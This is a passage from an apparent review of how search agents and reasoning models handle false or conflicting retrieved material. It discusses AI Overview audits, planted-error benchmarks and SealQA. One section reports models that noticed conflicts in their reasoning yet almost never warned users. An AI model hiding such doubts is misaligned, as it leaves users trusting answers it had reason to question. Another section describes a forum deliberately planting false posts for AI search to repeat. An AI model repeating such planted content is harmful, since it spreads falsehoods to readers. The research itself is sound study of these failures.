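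Wu and colleagues read a sample of the agent's wrong answers and found two recurring failures. In the first, the summary included two correct facts but left out the relation between them. The agent had retrieved everything it needed, but the planner could no longer connect the facts and answered wrongly. In the second, search results conflicted, and the synthesiser added a claim to the summary from a source that looked authoritative but was mistaken. In later rounds, the agent tended to look for evidence that agreed with the claim and to interpret new evidence based on it.

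Both failures could pass the test that Hirsch and colleagues used, because every sentence in the first summary is true and has a source, and a retrieved page supports the false claim in the second. A summary can therefore get a perfect score for source support and still lead to the wrong answer.

Wu and colleagues give no counts for either failure, but they show that the quality of the summary affects the answers. When they replaced the trained synthesiser with the same model before training and left the planner unchanged, the average score on three tests fell from 58.9% to 41.5%. Two larger models that kept the full search history instead hit a 64,000-token limit before answering on at least 59% of 100 sampled questions from BrowseComp, a test that requires long searches. Wu and colleagues suggest recording relations explicitly and rechecking the summary when new evidence contradicts it,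 but have not tested either idea.

### Google's AI Overviews

The most widely read summaries of web pages are Google's AI Overviews. Google's Gemini model writes them, and they appear above the ordinary search results with links to sources. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, using queries trending in the United States, about half of them on sport. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the searches (13.7%), and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

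Xu and colleagues saved the pages that each overview cited. They then had a model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the overviews into single claims and compare each claim with the full text of all the cited pages. Of 98,020 claims, 89.0% had support. The remaining 11.0%, or about one in nine, divide as follows:

- For 7.0% of claims, no cited page contained the information. One overview stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were on sale through AXS, a company that none of its sources mentioned.
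- For 2.7%, a cited page contradicted the claim. One overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, while its source explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.
- For 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

The average overview contained about 13 claims, so even this error rate left only 41.9% of overviews with support for every claim.

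The judge's verdicts matched human labels in 98 of the 100 cases that people checked. The larger uncertainty is that the crawler skipped social media and video sites, which supplied 14% of the citations, so the judge had no access to those pages. More than half of the unsupported claims were in overviews that cited at least one such site. If the missing pages supported all of those claims, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the unsupported share, because the numbers on a forecast page had often changed by the time the crawler saved it. The splitting step missed about one fact in six, and nobody knows how many of those had support.

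Xu and colleagues did not measure whether the claims were true, and even in the 2.7% of claims that the source contradicted, the source may be wrong rather than the claim.

### Measuring falsehood separately

*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) reports a test that the AI company Oumi ran for the New York Times. Oumi put questions from SimpleQA, which have known answers, to Google. GPT-5 checked the answers, and Oumi's own model checked each claim against the sources. Of 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3, 9% gave the wrong answer, 52% gave the right answer but included at least one unsupported claim, and 39% were right and fully supported. Of the individual claims, 67% were supported.

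The accuracy of an overview's answer was only loosely related to how well its sources supported its claims. The sources supported about 68% of claims in overviews with the right answer, and still supported about half in those with the wrong answer. But Oumi checked only whether the overview answered the question correctly, so an overview could give the right date of birth, add a false detail about the person's career, and still count as correct.

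Oumi also compared Gemini 2 with Gemini 3 on 158 questions for which it had usable results from both. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but overviews with a right answer and at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers, but they are shares of all 158. The shares of correct answers are about 42% and 60%. In this small sample, Gemini 3 was right more often, but its overviews were harder to verify.

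Google objected that SimpleQA isn't typical of what people search for and contains some wrong answers, and, according to The Decoder, said the study had "serious holes". A bigger problem for the support figures is probably that Oumi compared claims only with the passages the overview's links pointed to, along with each page's title and address, so a claim supported elsewhere on the page counted as unsupported. Xu and colleagues used the full pages, which is likely one reason they found a third as many unsupported claims.

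In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) audited overviews for 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a test for which physicians wrote lists of what a good answer should include and avoid. Agnoli and colleagues used an earlier public version of Oumi's judge, which rated 47.1% of cited statements as supported. Human checks showed that the judge was too strict, and their corrected estimate was 56.7% (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after the child bumped their head, but none of the cited pages gave that instruction.

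The three audits used different yardsticks, and their results differ accordingly.

| Audit | Searches | Text compared with each claim | Claims supported | Measure of falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Trending queries | All pages the overview cited | 89.0% | None |
| Webb | Short factual questions | Passages the links pointed to | 67% | 9% gave the wrong answer |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Health questions | Pages cited for that statement | 56.7% | 22.2% contained an error physicians had warned against, where they had named one |

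The health topic can't explain why the health audit found so much less support, because health was the best-supported category in the audit of trending queries, with 94.8% of claims supported, though that figure comes from only 74 overviews. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder and their judge was different. Question difficulty seems to have had only a small effect, since the uncorrected support rate was 52.2% for their simplest questions and 46.3% for their most complex. A stricter standard probably explains more. In the health audit, a statement needed support from a page cited for that statement, which is what a reader would check by following the link next to it. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page cited anywhere in the overview.

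The physicians' lists included a general check for incorrect information, which 93.4% of the overviews it applied to passed. But for 2,065 questions, the physicians had also named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid, such as advice to test blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. The overviews contained at least one of these claims for 22.2% of those questions. The rate is probably lower for health searches in general, because the physicians named errors they expected to find in an answer.

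Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate (the correlation was 0.01), and those that cited nothing were about as accurate as the rest. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write largely from what it learned in training and then look for pages that match, though their data can't confirm this. Their scoring may also hide a connection between support and accuracy. Of the accuracy points that overviews lost, 89% were for leaving out something the physicians wanted and only 11% were for stating something wrong, so the score is weak evidence about whether unsupported statements tend to be false.

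This result seems to conflict with Walters and colleagues' finding that cited pages contradicted most outdated answers and almost no current ones. But a page that contradicts a claim is much stronger evidence against it than a page that doesn't mention it. In the audit of trending queries, claims that no cited page mentioned outnumbered contradicted claims by more than two to one, so a single figure for unsupported claims mostly reflects the weaker kind of evidence.

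## What a reasoning model does with a wrong fact or formula

If a summary contains one wrong value, a model can reason correctly at every later step and still reach a wrong answer. Here is an invented illustration. A model has to work out how fast a solid ball accelerates as it rolls down a slope without slipping. It needs the ball's moment of inertia, I, which measures how hard an object is to set spinning. It searches and finds a page with two formulas, 2/5 MR² for a solid sphere and 2/3 MR² for a hollow one, where M is the mass and R is the radius. But the summary step attaches the second formula to the solid sphere. The model puts it into the correct equation for rolling,

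a = g sin θ / (1 + I/MR²)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. It gets 0.60 g sin θ. The right formula would have given 0.714 g sin θ, so the answer is 16% too low.

Many of the usual checks would miss this. The algebra and units are right, because the two formulas differ only in a number. The answer also looks sensible, because the ball accelerates more slowly than a block sliding without friction, and its acceleration doesn't depend on its mass or radius. Even a program that searched the page for the summary's formula would find it, next to the words "hollow sphere".

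Rereading the whole sentence on the page would expose the error, but in a system like Search-o1 the main reasoning chain no longer has the page. The model could still catch the error by reasoning from the moment of inertia of a solid disc, which is 1/2 MR². A solid sphere is a stack of thin discs, none wider than the sphere, so its moment of inertia can't exceed 1/2 MR², and a coefficient of 2/3 is too high. To find the exact coefficient, the model can add up the discs. With density ρ, the disc at height z contributes ½πρ(R² − z²)² dz, and the total from −R to R is (8/15)πρR⁵. Dividing by MR², where M = (4/3)πρR³, gives 2/5.

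The model in Search-o1's chemistry example recovered in much the same way, though this could not have worked for a wrong date or name. Researchers plant errors of both kinds to measure how often models catch them.

### One false statement in front of a question

*PHRBench* (2026) measures how a single error affects 18 models. It uses 460 questions in chemistry, biomedicine, physics and programming. Each question has one version that begins with a true statement. Each science question also has ten versions, and each programming question three, that begin with a statement containing one planted error. GPT-4o wrote the statements, and human reviewers and then Gemini 3 Pro checked them. Each model answered every version ten times.

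In one question, the model must pick which of four alcohols has the highest boiling point. The answer is butan-1-ol, but the false statement is that more branching raises the boiling point, which is the reverse of the true rule. A model that relies on it will choose the most branched alcohol. In a programming question, the task is to find the biggest even number between x and y, or return −1 if there is none. The false statement is that x is never larger than y, but one of the examples in the question has x = 13 and y = 12, so a model can catch the error by rereading the question.

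Average accuracy was 46.1% with a true statement and 38.3% with a false one. The true statements can help, so not all of this gap is harm from the false ones. In the alcohol question, the true statement explains that branching can weaken the attraction between molecules, which is most of what a model needs to know. The main results don't include accuracy without a statement, so they don't give a harm rate.

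The table shows eight of the models. The last three columns give the share of answers in which the model accepted the false statement, bypassed it, or identified and corrected it. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Right, true statement | Right, false statement | Accepted | Bypassed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 61.6 | 44.7 | 41 | 55 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5 | 46.4 | 46 | 43 | 12 |
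| Qwen3-235B | 58.2 | 47.4 | 33 | 28 | 39 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 47 | 33 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 52.2 | 44.2 | 39 | 34 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 43.8 | 47 | 27 | 26 |
| GLM-4-9B | 32.3 | 22.4 | 20 | 78 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 32 | 60 | 8 |

*PHRBench* provides mixed evidence that stronger models are generally more vulnerable to false context. The paper concludes that they are, and calls this a "strong-model trap", because they lost more points. But they also had more right answers to lose. Qwen2.5-72B lost 8.0 points and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 4.0, yet each lost about the same share of its right answers, 15% and 16%. In the Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, the larger models did lose a bigger share, but GLM-4-9B, one of the weakest models tested, lost the biggest share overall, 31%.

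On average, the 18 models accepted the error in 40% of their answers, bypassed it in 45% and corrected it in 15%. Within a model family, larger models corrected the error more often. Correcting it didn't guarantee a right answer. Qwen3-235B corrected the error in 39% of its answers, but it both corrected the error and reached the right answer in only 25%. In some of the other 14%, the question may have been too hard for it.

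Accepting a false statement doesn't always lead to a wrong answer either. In one physics question about what a wave transfers, the false statement involves the ether, a substance that physicists once thought filled all space. A model can accept that the ether exists and still give the correct answer, energy. Models kept about 98% of their accuracy when the planted error was an outdated or pseudoscientific theory like this one. Accuracy fell most with statements that may hold in general but not under the conditions of the question. The sphere example is close to this type, because its formula is right for a different sphere.

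The test is limited evidence about reasoning models because several of the models, such as GPT-4o, are not reasoning models, and because the answers were short. Average answer length ranged from 45 tokens for GPT-5.2 to 415 for Qwen3-235B, while a long chain of reasoning can run to thousands. GPT-5.2's 4% correction rate may partly reflect brevity, since 45 tokens leave little room to point out an error. A model that rejected the statement without saying so would probably count as having bypassed it.

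### One false claim in a summary

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to summarise three named documents at a time, drawn from research papers and nineteenth-century novels. The model could send each title to a sub-agent, a second model that does part of the work, which returned a five-sentence summary. In some runs, the researchers replaced one main claim in each of the sub-agent's summaries with a false one. In one summary, for example, the false claim was that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution, when its defining feature is attention.

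The models repeated the false claim 40.1% of the time. When the researchers added a false claim and left the true ones in place, the rate was 27.3%. These figures understate how much the models relied on the summaries, because a model that shortens a summary may drop the false claim by chance. Six of the models passed on the main claim 68.1% of the time when it was true and 39.0% when it was false, so they filtered out some errors.

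The models probably avoided repeating false claims mostly by recognising the document. The 14 models repeated 24.0% of the false claims about well-known older papers, 40.8% of those about novels, and 55.4% of those about papers published after the models' training. The six models repeated true claims at a rate not much higher than that last figure. So when a model had no prior knowledge of a paper, it seems to have treated false claims about it much like true ones.

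The models couldn't check the source because the sub-agent never returned the document, so the experiment can't show how often a model would check if it could. The experiment does match the situation in Search-o1.

A second experiment used a false claim that bore directly on the answer. Yang and colleagues gave seven models 60 multiple-choice questions about long stories, along with a sub-agent's report of eight to ten sentences on each story. With an accurate report, the models answered 99.2% correctly. When the researchers changed one decisive sentence, the models chose the answer it pointed to 94.7% of the time. Closed-book, they scored only 40.3% with four options per question, so they usually had good reason to trust the report over their own guess. The harm rate was at least 91.9% on questions they usually answered correctly closed-book, but some of those correct answers were probably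 lucky guesses.

This experiment gives the clearest evidence that an error in a summary can determine the final answer. The accurate information in the rest of each report did almost nothing to prevent this.

### False answers in search results

Models might be less likely to adopt an error when they can answer the question correctly without retrieval. To test this, Yang and colleagues gave the 14 models 418 factual questions and let them search the web. Before the results reached a model, GPT-5.6-Luna rewrote them to support one of three kinds of false answer and removed every mention of the correct answer. The last column gives the adoption rate on questions that the model had answered correctly in at least two of three closed-book attempts. This rate is a minimum for the harm rate because it leaves out cases where the model switched from the correct answer to a wrong answer other than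 the planted one.

| False answer | Example, for the chancellor of Germany | Adopted, all questions | Adopted, right closed-book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Invented or absurd | Teslan Fengrave | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Taken from an unrelated question | 11 | 12.6% | 6.6% |

The models were clearly more likely to accept a plausible error, but they sometimes accepted even the number 11 as the name of a chancellor. They also got old, settled facts wrong. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results.

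Four stronger models took a smaller version of the test, with 90 questions and only plausible false answers. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted 49% to 59% of the false answers. On questions they had answered correctly closed-book, the rates were 33% to 40%. The samples are too small to rank the four models, and the confidence interval for Sonnet 5 runs from 14% to 55%.

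These conditions, like those in LiveBrowseComp, are harsher than an ordinary search. Every altered result supported the same false answer, and searching again only produced more altered results. In practice, a model will often find at least one correct page.

### Does reasoning help?

Yang and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen3, each in a version that thinks before answering and a version that does not. The table shows how often, in per cent, each version replaced a correct closed-book answer with a plausible false one. It also covers a third tool, a code executor, which runs programs that the model writes. The researchers multiplied or divided each number in the executor's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2, and in half the problems they also reversed the sign.

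| Model | Web search, without → with thinking | Summaries | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 75.2 → 38.5 | 21.5 → 24.0 | 52.2 → 37.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 66.4 → 44.1 | 21.4 → 22.7 | 34.0 → 17.0 |

Thinking helped a good deal with search results and calculations, but not with summaries. This may be because summarizing a text gives a model little reason to question it, whereas answering a question or solving a problem makes the model compare the result with what it knows. Across all the summaries, however, including those of documents the models did not know, the thinking versions repeated somewhat fewer errors. The comparison involves only one family of models, so it is weak evidence about reasoning in general.

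In the calculation tests, the 14 models adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept the right sign, but only 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. Among the wrong numbers with the right sign, they adopted 20.5% of sums and 64.4% of products, probably because addition is easier to check. These results suggest that the 16% error in the rolling ball example would be hard to spot, since it changes neither the sign nor the rough size of the answer.

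When the same wrong numbers appeared in the user's message and the models had no code executor, adoption by six of the models fell from 40.2% to 1.8%, presumably because they did the calculations themselves. In the original condition, the instructions had told them to use the tool, which may have discouraged them from rejecting its result. For web search, moving the text into the user's message made almost no difference (75.4% against 77.4%), perhaps because a model can't work out who holds an office the way it can redo a calculation.

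### Noticing an error and repeating it anyway

The problem sometimes appears in a model's reasoning before the model gives the wrong answer. Yang and colleagues looked at 670 cases in which the thinking version of Qwen3-235B had adopted a plausible false answer from a search. In 59% of them, the reasoning included doubts about the search results or a mention of a conflict, and in 29% it included the right answer. None of the 670 final answers included a warning to the user. When the false value came from the code executor, the reasoning included a mention of a conflict in 96% of 173 cases and the right value in 64%, but only 12 answers included a warning.

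These rates may be somewhat high because GPT-5.6-Luna identified the conflicts, and when people checked a sample of search cases, about 16% of those it had flagged were false alarms. The figures also cover only cases that ended in the wrong answer. They show that a model can notice a conflict and still answer wrongly, but not how often noticing one leads to a correction.

Warnings were rare for almost every model. Across web search and the code executor, models warned the user about a planted error in 4.2% of the answers that contained one. Muse-Glimmer-30B gave about two-thirds of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%. The researchers did not measure warnings in the summary task.

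They then tried several remedies on six of the models. An instruction to compare each tool's output with prior knowledge reduced the repetition of false claims in summaries from 39.0% to 29.3%, but it also reduced the repetition of true claims from 68.1% to 63.7%. An instruction to verify conflicts with further tool calls reduced the repetition of false claims only to 35.2%, but did not reduce the use of true ones. In web search, the same instruction cut adoption of the false answer only from 75.4% to 70.0%, which is unsurprising because further searches returned the same answer.

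Further training on web search gave little benefit. The most consistent method, which rewarded models for preferring responses that resisted false results, lowered adoption of those results by at most 4.7 percentage points in three models. Training on examples of successful answers made one of the three adopt more false results.

### False documents that do not agree

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026), in *DeepStress*, tested the effect of false documents that may be inconsistent with one another. They replaced the search engine with Gemma-4-31B, a model that wrote one new document for each search. They varied one property at a time, either whether the source looked trustworthy, whether the document was relevant, or whether its facts were right. The varied property held for all, half or none of the documents, while the other two held for all of them.

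The 12 systems were GPT-5 nano and GPT-5 mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort, and six open search agents. They answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which mostly covers facts in Wikipedia, and 200 much more obscure questions from BrowseComp-Plus.

When every document was false, GPT-5 mini at medium effort still answered 60% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, but almost no system answered any BrowseComp-Plus question correctly. In a closed-book test, the systems already knew many of the HotpotQA answers but hardly any of the BrowseComp-Plus answers, which suggests that memory can protect a model from false documents. This seems at odds with the high harm rates in the web search experiment by Yang and colleagues, but differences in the documents may explain why. The errors in *DeepStress* were severe, and separate documents could contradict each other, whereas every altered result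 in the web search experiment supported one plausible answer.

Models also found false documents harder to reject than irrelevant ones. SpiqaDR, a small agent for searching scientific papers, abstained on 38.0% of questions when all the documents were irrelevant, but on only 15.2% when they were relevant but false. DR-Tulu, a deep research model, gave wrong answers to 33.8% of questions with irrelevant documents and 59.1% with false ones.

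Obvious signs of an unreliable source had little effect on several systems. In this test, the documents were factually correct but attributed to known fake or misleading websites. Search-R1 scored between 78% and 80% whether none or all of its sources looked unreliable. Ignoring the signs didn't lower its score here, but this result gives no reason to expect it to be more cautious when a dubious site is wrong. GPT-5 mini at high effort reacted strongly, using up its limit of 100 searches without answering in 62.7% of runs, compared with 32.0% when the sources looked trustworthy.

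Rousseau and colleagues propose a score that rewards this kind of caution. A right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. A system that abstains or runs out of searches scores 1 − ρ, where ρ is the product of the shares of trustworthy, relevant and true documents. If every document is false, ρ is 0 and abstaining scores 1. GPT-5 mini at high effort had the best average score in the worst conditions, 0.96, though only 27% of its answers were right. But with fully reliable documents it answered 63% correctly, compared with 81% at medium effort, and it often kept searching until it hit the limit. Its high score probably comes more from a general tendency to keep searching than from skill at telling good documents from bad.

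The main limitation is that each search returned a single synthetic document, whereas a real search returns several pages that a model can compare. None of the systems used a summary step that might have removed a warning sign or added an error. In 13 of 69 assessments, human checkers judged that a supposedly true document contained an error.

### DuckDuckGo and the rabies report

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature generated the claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, who had also died of it. Both men were alive. A screenshot of the result shows the query "when did trump die of rabies", which already assumed that Trump was dead.

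Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, connects the false story to r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members write false posts for AI systems to pick up. Vance's death from rabies was one of their favourite made-up stories. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* records that the answer cited a false article from the site WKNA49 and an unrelated ABC News report. DuckDuckGo said its tool had been "deliberately tricked" and corrected the result.

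The summary was also at fault. A real ABC News report on another subject made the story look supported when it was not. Dellinger also blames the AI for combining several sources badly and inventing connections between them. If the WKNA49 article reported only Vance's death, the model added Trump's, perhaps because the query suggested it. If the article reported both deaths, the model repeated its source's factual error.

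DuckDuckGo's AI tools use several outside models, and it is not clear which one wrote the answer. Yang and colleagues tested three of them, GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-5.4 mini and gpt-oss-120b, in their web search experiment. The three models adopted between 72% and 83% of the plausible false answers and between 22% and 46% of the invented or absurd ones. The claim that two presidents died of rabies would count as absurd, but these rates suggest that a few false pages could mislead any of the three.

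## SealQA: questions whose search results conflict or do not help

In the experiments above, researchers planted the errors. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEALQA*, instead wrote questions for which an ordinary Google search returns misleading or useless pages. One of them asks which two countries share the longest continuous international border. The answer is Kazakhstan and Russia. Canada and the United States share the longest border in total, but Alaska's part of it is separate from the rest. To answer correctly, a model has to account for the word "continuous" and find a page that does the same.

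Six researchers built SealQA over eight months, spending more than an hour on each question. Each question needed a single answer supported by at least one web page. The writers labelled each question by how often its answer changes, the year it last changed, and the kind of results a search should return. "Conflicting" results mix right and wrong answers, and "unhelpful" results contain no right answer. At least two reviewers and then an expert checked every question. The writers revised each one until several models had failed it repeatedly.

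SEAL-HARD is the full set of 254 questions. SEAL-0 is a subset of 111 that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Llama 4 Scout all failed to answer correctly in 10 to 15 attempts, both with and without web access. GPT-4.1 therefore scored 0% on SEAL-0 because of how the questions were chosen. The rest of SEAL-HARD is much easier for a strong model. GPT-5 with search scored 43.2% on SEAL-0 and 63.8% on SEAL-HARD, which implies that it answered about 80% of the other 143 questions correctly.

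SealQA includes only questions that models with web access failed to answer correctly, so it leaves out those that a simple search would have fixed. It can show that real search results mislead models and that some systems handle them better than others, but it can't show how often search makes answers worse on ordinary questions.

### Opposite effects on R1 and GPT-5

Pham and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 search results through FreshPrompt, a form of standard RAG that sends the question to Google and pastes the results into the prompt. GPT-5 used its built-in agentic search and ran at high reasoning effort, a setting that makes the model reason for longer. The table gives the percentage of SEAL-HARD questions each model answered correctly, first closed-book and then with search.

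| Questions | R1, pasted results | GPT-5, built-in search |
|---|---|---|
| All 254 | 22.4 → 11.0 | 37.8 → 63.8 |
| Answer never changes | 32.9 → 15.2 | 48.1 → 64.6 |
| Answer changes over several years | 24.3 → 9.9 | 42.3 → 69.4 |
| Answer changes within a year | 6.2 → 7.8 | 17.2 → 53.1 |
| Answer last changed before 2024 | 35.6 → 14.8 | 50.0 → 67.1 |
| Answer last changed in 2024 | 8.2 → 6.1 | 30.8 → 61.5 |
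| Answer last changed in 2025 | 0.0 → 5.4 | 15.9 → 58.0 |
| Search results unhelpful | 20.9 → 9.1 | 36.4 → 62.7 |
| Search results conflicting | 23.6 → 12.5 | 38.9 → 64.6 |

R1 went from 57 right answers to 28, so it lost at least 29 of the 57, or 51% (11.4/22.4). With the pasted results, it also gained three right answers on questions whose answers last changed in 2025, where it previously had none. It must therefore have lost at least 32 of its original 57, a harm rate of at least 56%.

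Some of those 32 may have become refusals rather than false answers. Pham and colleagues note that R1 declined to answer more often than models such as GPT-4.1 and o3, and their accuracy score counts a refusal as a failure. Search results that contradict a right answer can therefore lower a model's score without making it hallucinate.

With search, R1 lost right answers mainly where it had known the most. It fell from 53 right answers to 22 on questions whose answers last changed before 2024, and from 26 to 12 on questions whose answers never change, where a search could add almost nothing new. It gained only three right answers on questions from 2025 and a net of one on questions whose answers change within a year. The harm-rate formula predicts this pattern.

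R1 lost about as much when the search results were unhelpful (11.8 points) as when they conflicted (11.1 points). So having a right answer among the conflicting results seems to have helped it little. The drop with unhelpful results also means that text containing no right answer can be enough to make R1 miss a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

GPT-5 answered 66 more questions correctly with search, so it must have corrected at least 42% of its closed-book errors. Its gain was as large on the "unhelpful" questions as on the "conflicting" ones. A question is labelled "unhelpful" if Google's results for its original wording don't contain the right answer, but GPT-5 writes its own queries and can search again, so it can find pages that the original wording would not. FreshPrompt searches for the question as written, and the question writers designed that search to fail.

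### Are reasoning models especially vulnerable?

Pham and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning models such as R1 and o3-mini can be highly vulnerable to noisy search results. Their evidence for o3-mini is inconsistent. In the paper's main table, its accuracy rose from 12.6% to 14.2% with search results pasted into the prompt, but the breakdowns by question type imply that it fell to 11.4%. Other reasoning models improved with the same method, including Qwen3-235B, from 4.3% to 11.4%, and gpt-oss-120b, from 10.6% to 16.9%.

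R1 scored 11.0% and Qwen3-235B 11.4%, though R1 had answered about five times as many questions correctly before the text was pasted in. Most likely, both models took most of their answers from that text. If so, R1 did worse after the change because it had more correct answers to lose, and its reasoning training may have had little to do with the drop.

One table also gives different scores for R1, 19.3% closed-book and 15.4% with pasted results instead of 22.4% and 11.0%. Those figures match the totals for R1-0528, an updated version that the appendix lists separately, so the row is probably mislabelled. The updated model's total fell much less, from 49 right answers to 39, though the breakdown by how often answers change shows that it lost at least 14 of the original 49 (29%). The 56% harm rate therefore comes from one version of R1 with one search method.

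### Pasted results against trained search

R1 and GPT-5 differ in far more than how they search, so comparing them can't show which search method is better. GPT-4.1 offers a fairer test because Pham and colleagues ran it with both pasted results and built-in search. It answered 38 questions correctly closed-book, 37 with pasted results and 52 with built-in search. This supports their suggestion that training a model to write and carry out searches works better than pasting results into its prompt, though the two methods may also have returned different pages from different search engines. But GPT-4.1 mini fell from 35 correct answers to 30 with built-in search, so the method doesn't always help.

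SealQA also tested Self-Ask, which has the model break the question into smaller ones and search for each. It generally beat FreshPrompt, presumably because the smaller questions lack the wording that brings up misleading pages. It still lowered the accuracy of R1 and o3-mini.

Later work gives better evidence that training matters. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, to search. Before this training, the model scored 28.8% on SEAL-0 in their test system. It scored 34.2% after learning to imitate example searches, and 50.0% after reinforcement learning on its own searches. The search engine and page reader stayed the same. The training may have improved the model's reasoning as well as its searching, but SEAL-0's questions were chosen for their bad search results, so the 21-point gain shows that a model can learn to cope with such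 results.

A capable model with ordinary search tools can still do badly on these questions. In *Similar Accuracy, Unequal Evidence*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on a sample of 100 SEAL-HARD questions with three commercial search services, one at a time. The model could search repeatedly and open pages. It answered 25 questions correctly with Brave, 25 with Tavily and 26 with Firecrawl, far below the 63.8% that the older GPT-5 had reached on the full set. Selvam and Ghosh don't state the reasoning effort, and GPT-5.4 searched only two or three times and opened about one page per question, so a set-up that searched and read more might have done much better.

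Their study used a second model, Kimi-K2.6, to label whether each search result and opened page supported or contradicted the right answer. The labels agreed with a human check in 94% of clear cases.

| Number of questions out of 100 | Brave | Tavily | Firecrawl |
|---|---|---|---|
| First search returned support for the right answer | 24 | 12 | 9 |
| Support appeared at any point, including in opened pages | 33 | 24 | 19 |
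| At least one search result contradicted the right answer | 27 | 21 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4 answered correctly | 25 | 25 | 26 |

For at least two-thirds of the questions, the model never received usable support for the right answer. Missing evidence was a more common problem in this set-up than contradicting results, even though the test was built around conflict. With Firecrawl, at least seven of the right answers had no visible support, so the model probably took them from memory or guessed.

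It is hard to count how often the retrieved material supports the right answer. A simple text search found the words of the right answer in the retrieved material for more than half the questions, including 53 to 57 that the model got wrong. But many of the answers are short numbers or common names, and a page can contain "5" without answering a question whose answer is five.

In other cases the search results contained the evidence, but the model did not use it. One question asked how many times Blake Shelton had won a television contest, as coach of the winning singer, within a certain period. One search result listed the five seasons that counted, while others gave his lifetime total of nine. The model answered nine without opening a page. On the border question, the model gave the top result's answer, Canada and the United States, although results further down kept the word "continuous"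 and named Kazakhstan and Russia.

The three services led to nearly the same number of correct answers, but not always on the same questions. Only ten questions were answered correctly with all three services, and 44 with at least one. Some of this variation would probably appear if the researchers reran the same service, which they did not do. Still, similar overall scores are weak evidence that two search tools will mislead a model on the same questions.

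### With the right page in hand

To separate the effects of poor search results from those of poor reading, Pham and colleagues gave some models only a document that contained or implied the right answer. GPT-4.1 scored 48.0%, o3-mini 56.7%, Llama 4 Scout 33.5% and R1 (probably the updated version) 49.2%. These scores are two to six times the models' scores with search, so better retrieval would help a lot. But even with only the right document, most of these models failed about half the questions.

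Some of these failures probably come from questions that need more than one page. One question asks how many offices Google has opened across three regions since the start of 2022, and the reference answer comes from comparing an old version of a Wikipedia page with the current one. Other questions require the model to sort a table and count the rows that meet several conditions. Hu and colleagues call these interpretation failures, and no search engine can fix them.

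Adding distractors lowered scores. In LongSeal, a third version of the test, the model receives the right document mixed with 12, 20 or 30 distractors. With the right document placed first, GPT-4o mini scored 24.0% with 12 distractors, 6.3% with 20 and 3.9% with 30. GPT-4.1 mini's score fell much less, from 32.7% to 29.5%. The position of the right document made no consistent difference, although earlier research had found that models tend to overlook documents in the middle of a long prompt. Resistance to distractors varied widely between models, but none of them was a reasoning model, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning improves it.

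People find the questions hard too. Five graduate-level researchers who had not helped write the test each answered 50 SEAL-HARD questions, using Google freely for up to 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8%, and the best scored 64.0%. They then received five pages for each question, one with the right answer and four that were misleading or conflicting. The average rose to 50.4% and the best score to 72.0%, though part of that rise may have come from having a second try.

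On the same 50 questions, o3 scored 28.0% at high effort and GPT-4.1 scored 6.0%. Pham and colleagues did not report a GPT-5 score for this sample. GPT-5 scored 63.8% on the full set, which is close to the best person's score, but the sample seems harder than the rest, since GPT-4.1 scored 20.5% on the full set.

The human scores also raise a doubt about what the test measures. Careful readers given the right page missed half the questions, so some of the difficulty must lie in the wording. One question asks for the smallest cube number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways. The expected answer is that no such number exists. The question resembles a famous fact about 1729, which is the smallest number that is the sum of two positive cubes in two different ways but is not itself a cube. A model that answers 1729 has been misled by pages about this fact, but it has also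 misread the question.

### Does more reasoning help?

Pham and colleagues report that longer reasoning does not reliably improve results on SealQA. They ran OpenAI's models on SEAL-0 at three levels of reasoning effort. The table gives the percentage of right answers, with the implied number out of 111 in brackets.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, built-in search | 11.7 (13) | 17.1 (19) | 14.4 (16) |
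| o4-mini, built-in search | 6.3 (7) | 5.4 (6) | 4.5 (5) |
| o3-mini, pasted results | 1.8 (2) | 2.7 (3) | 1.8 (2) |

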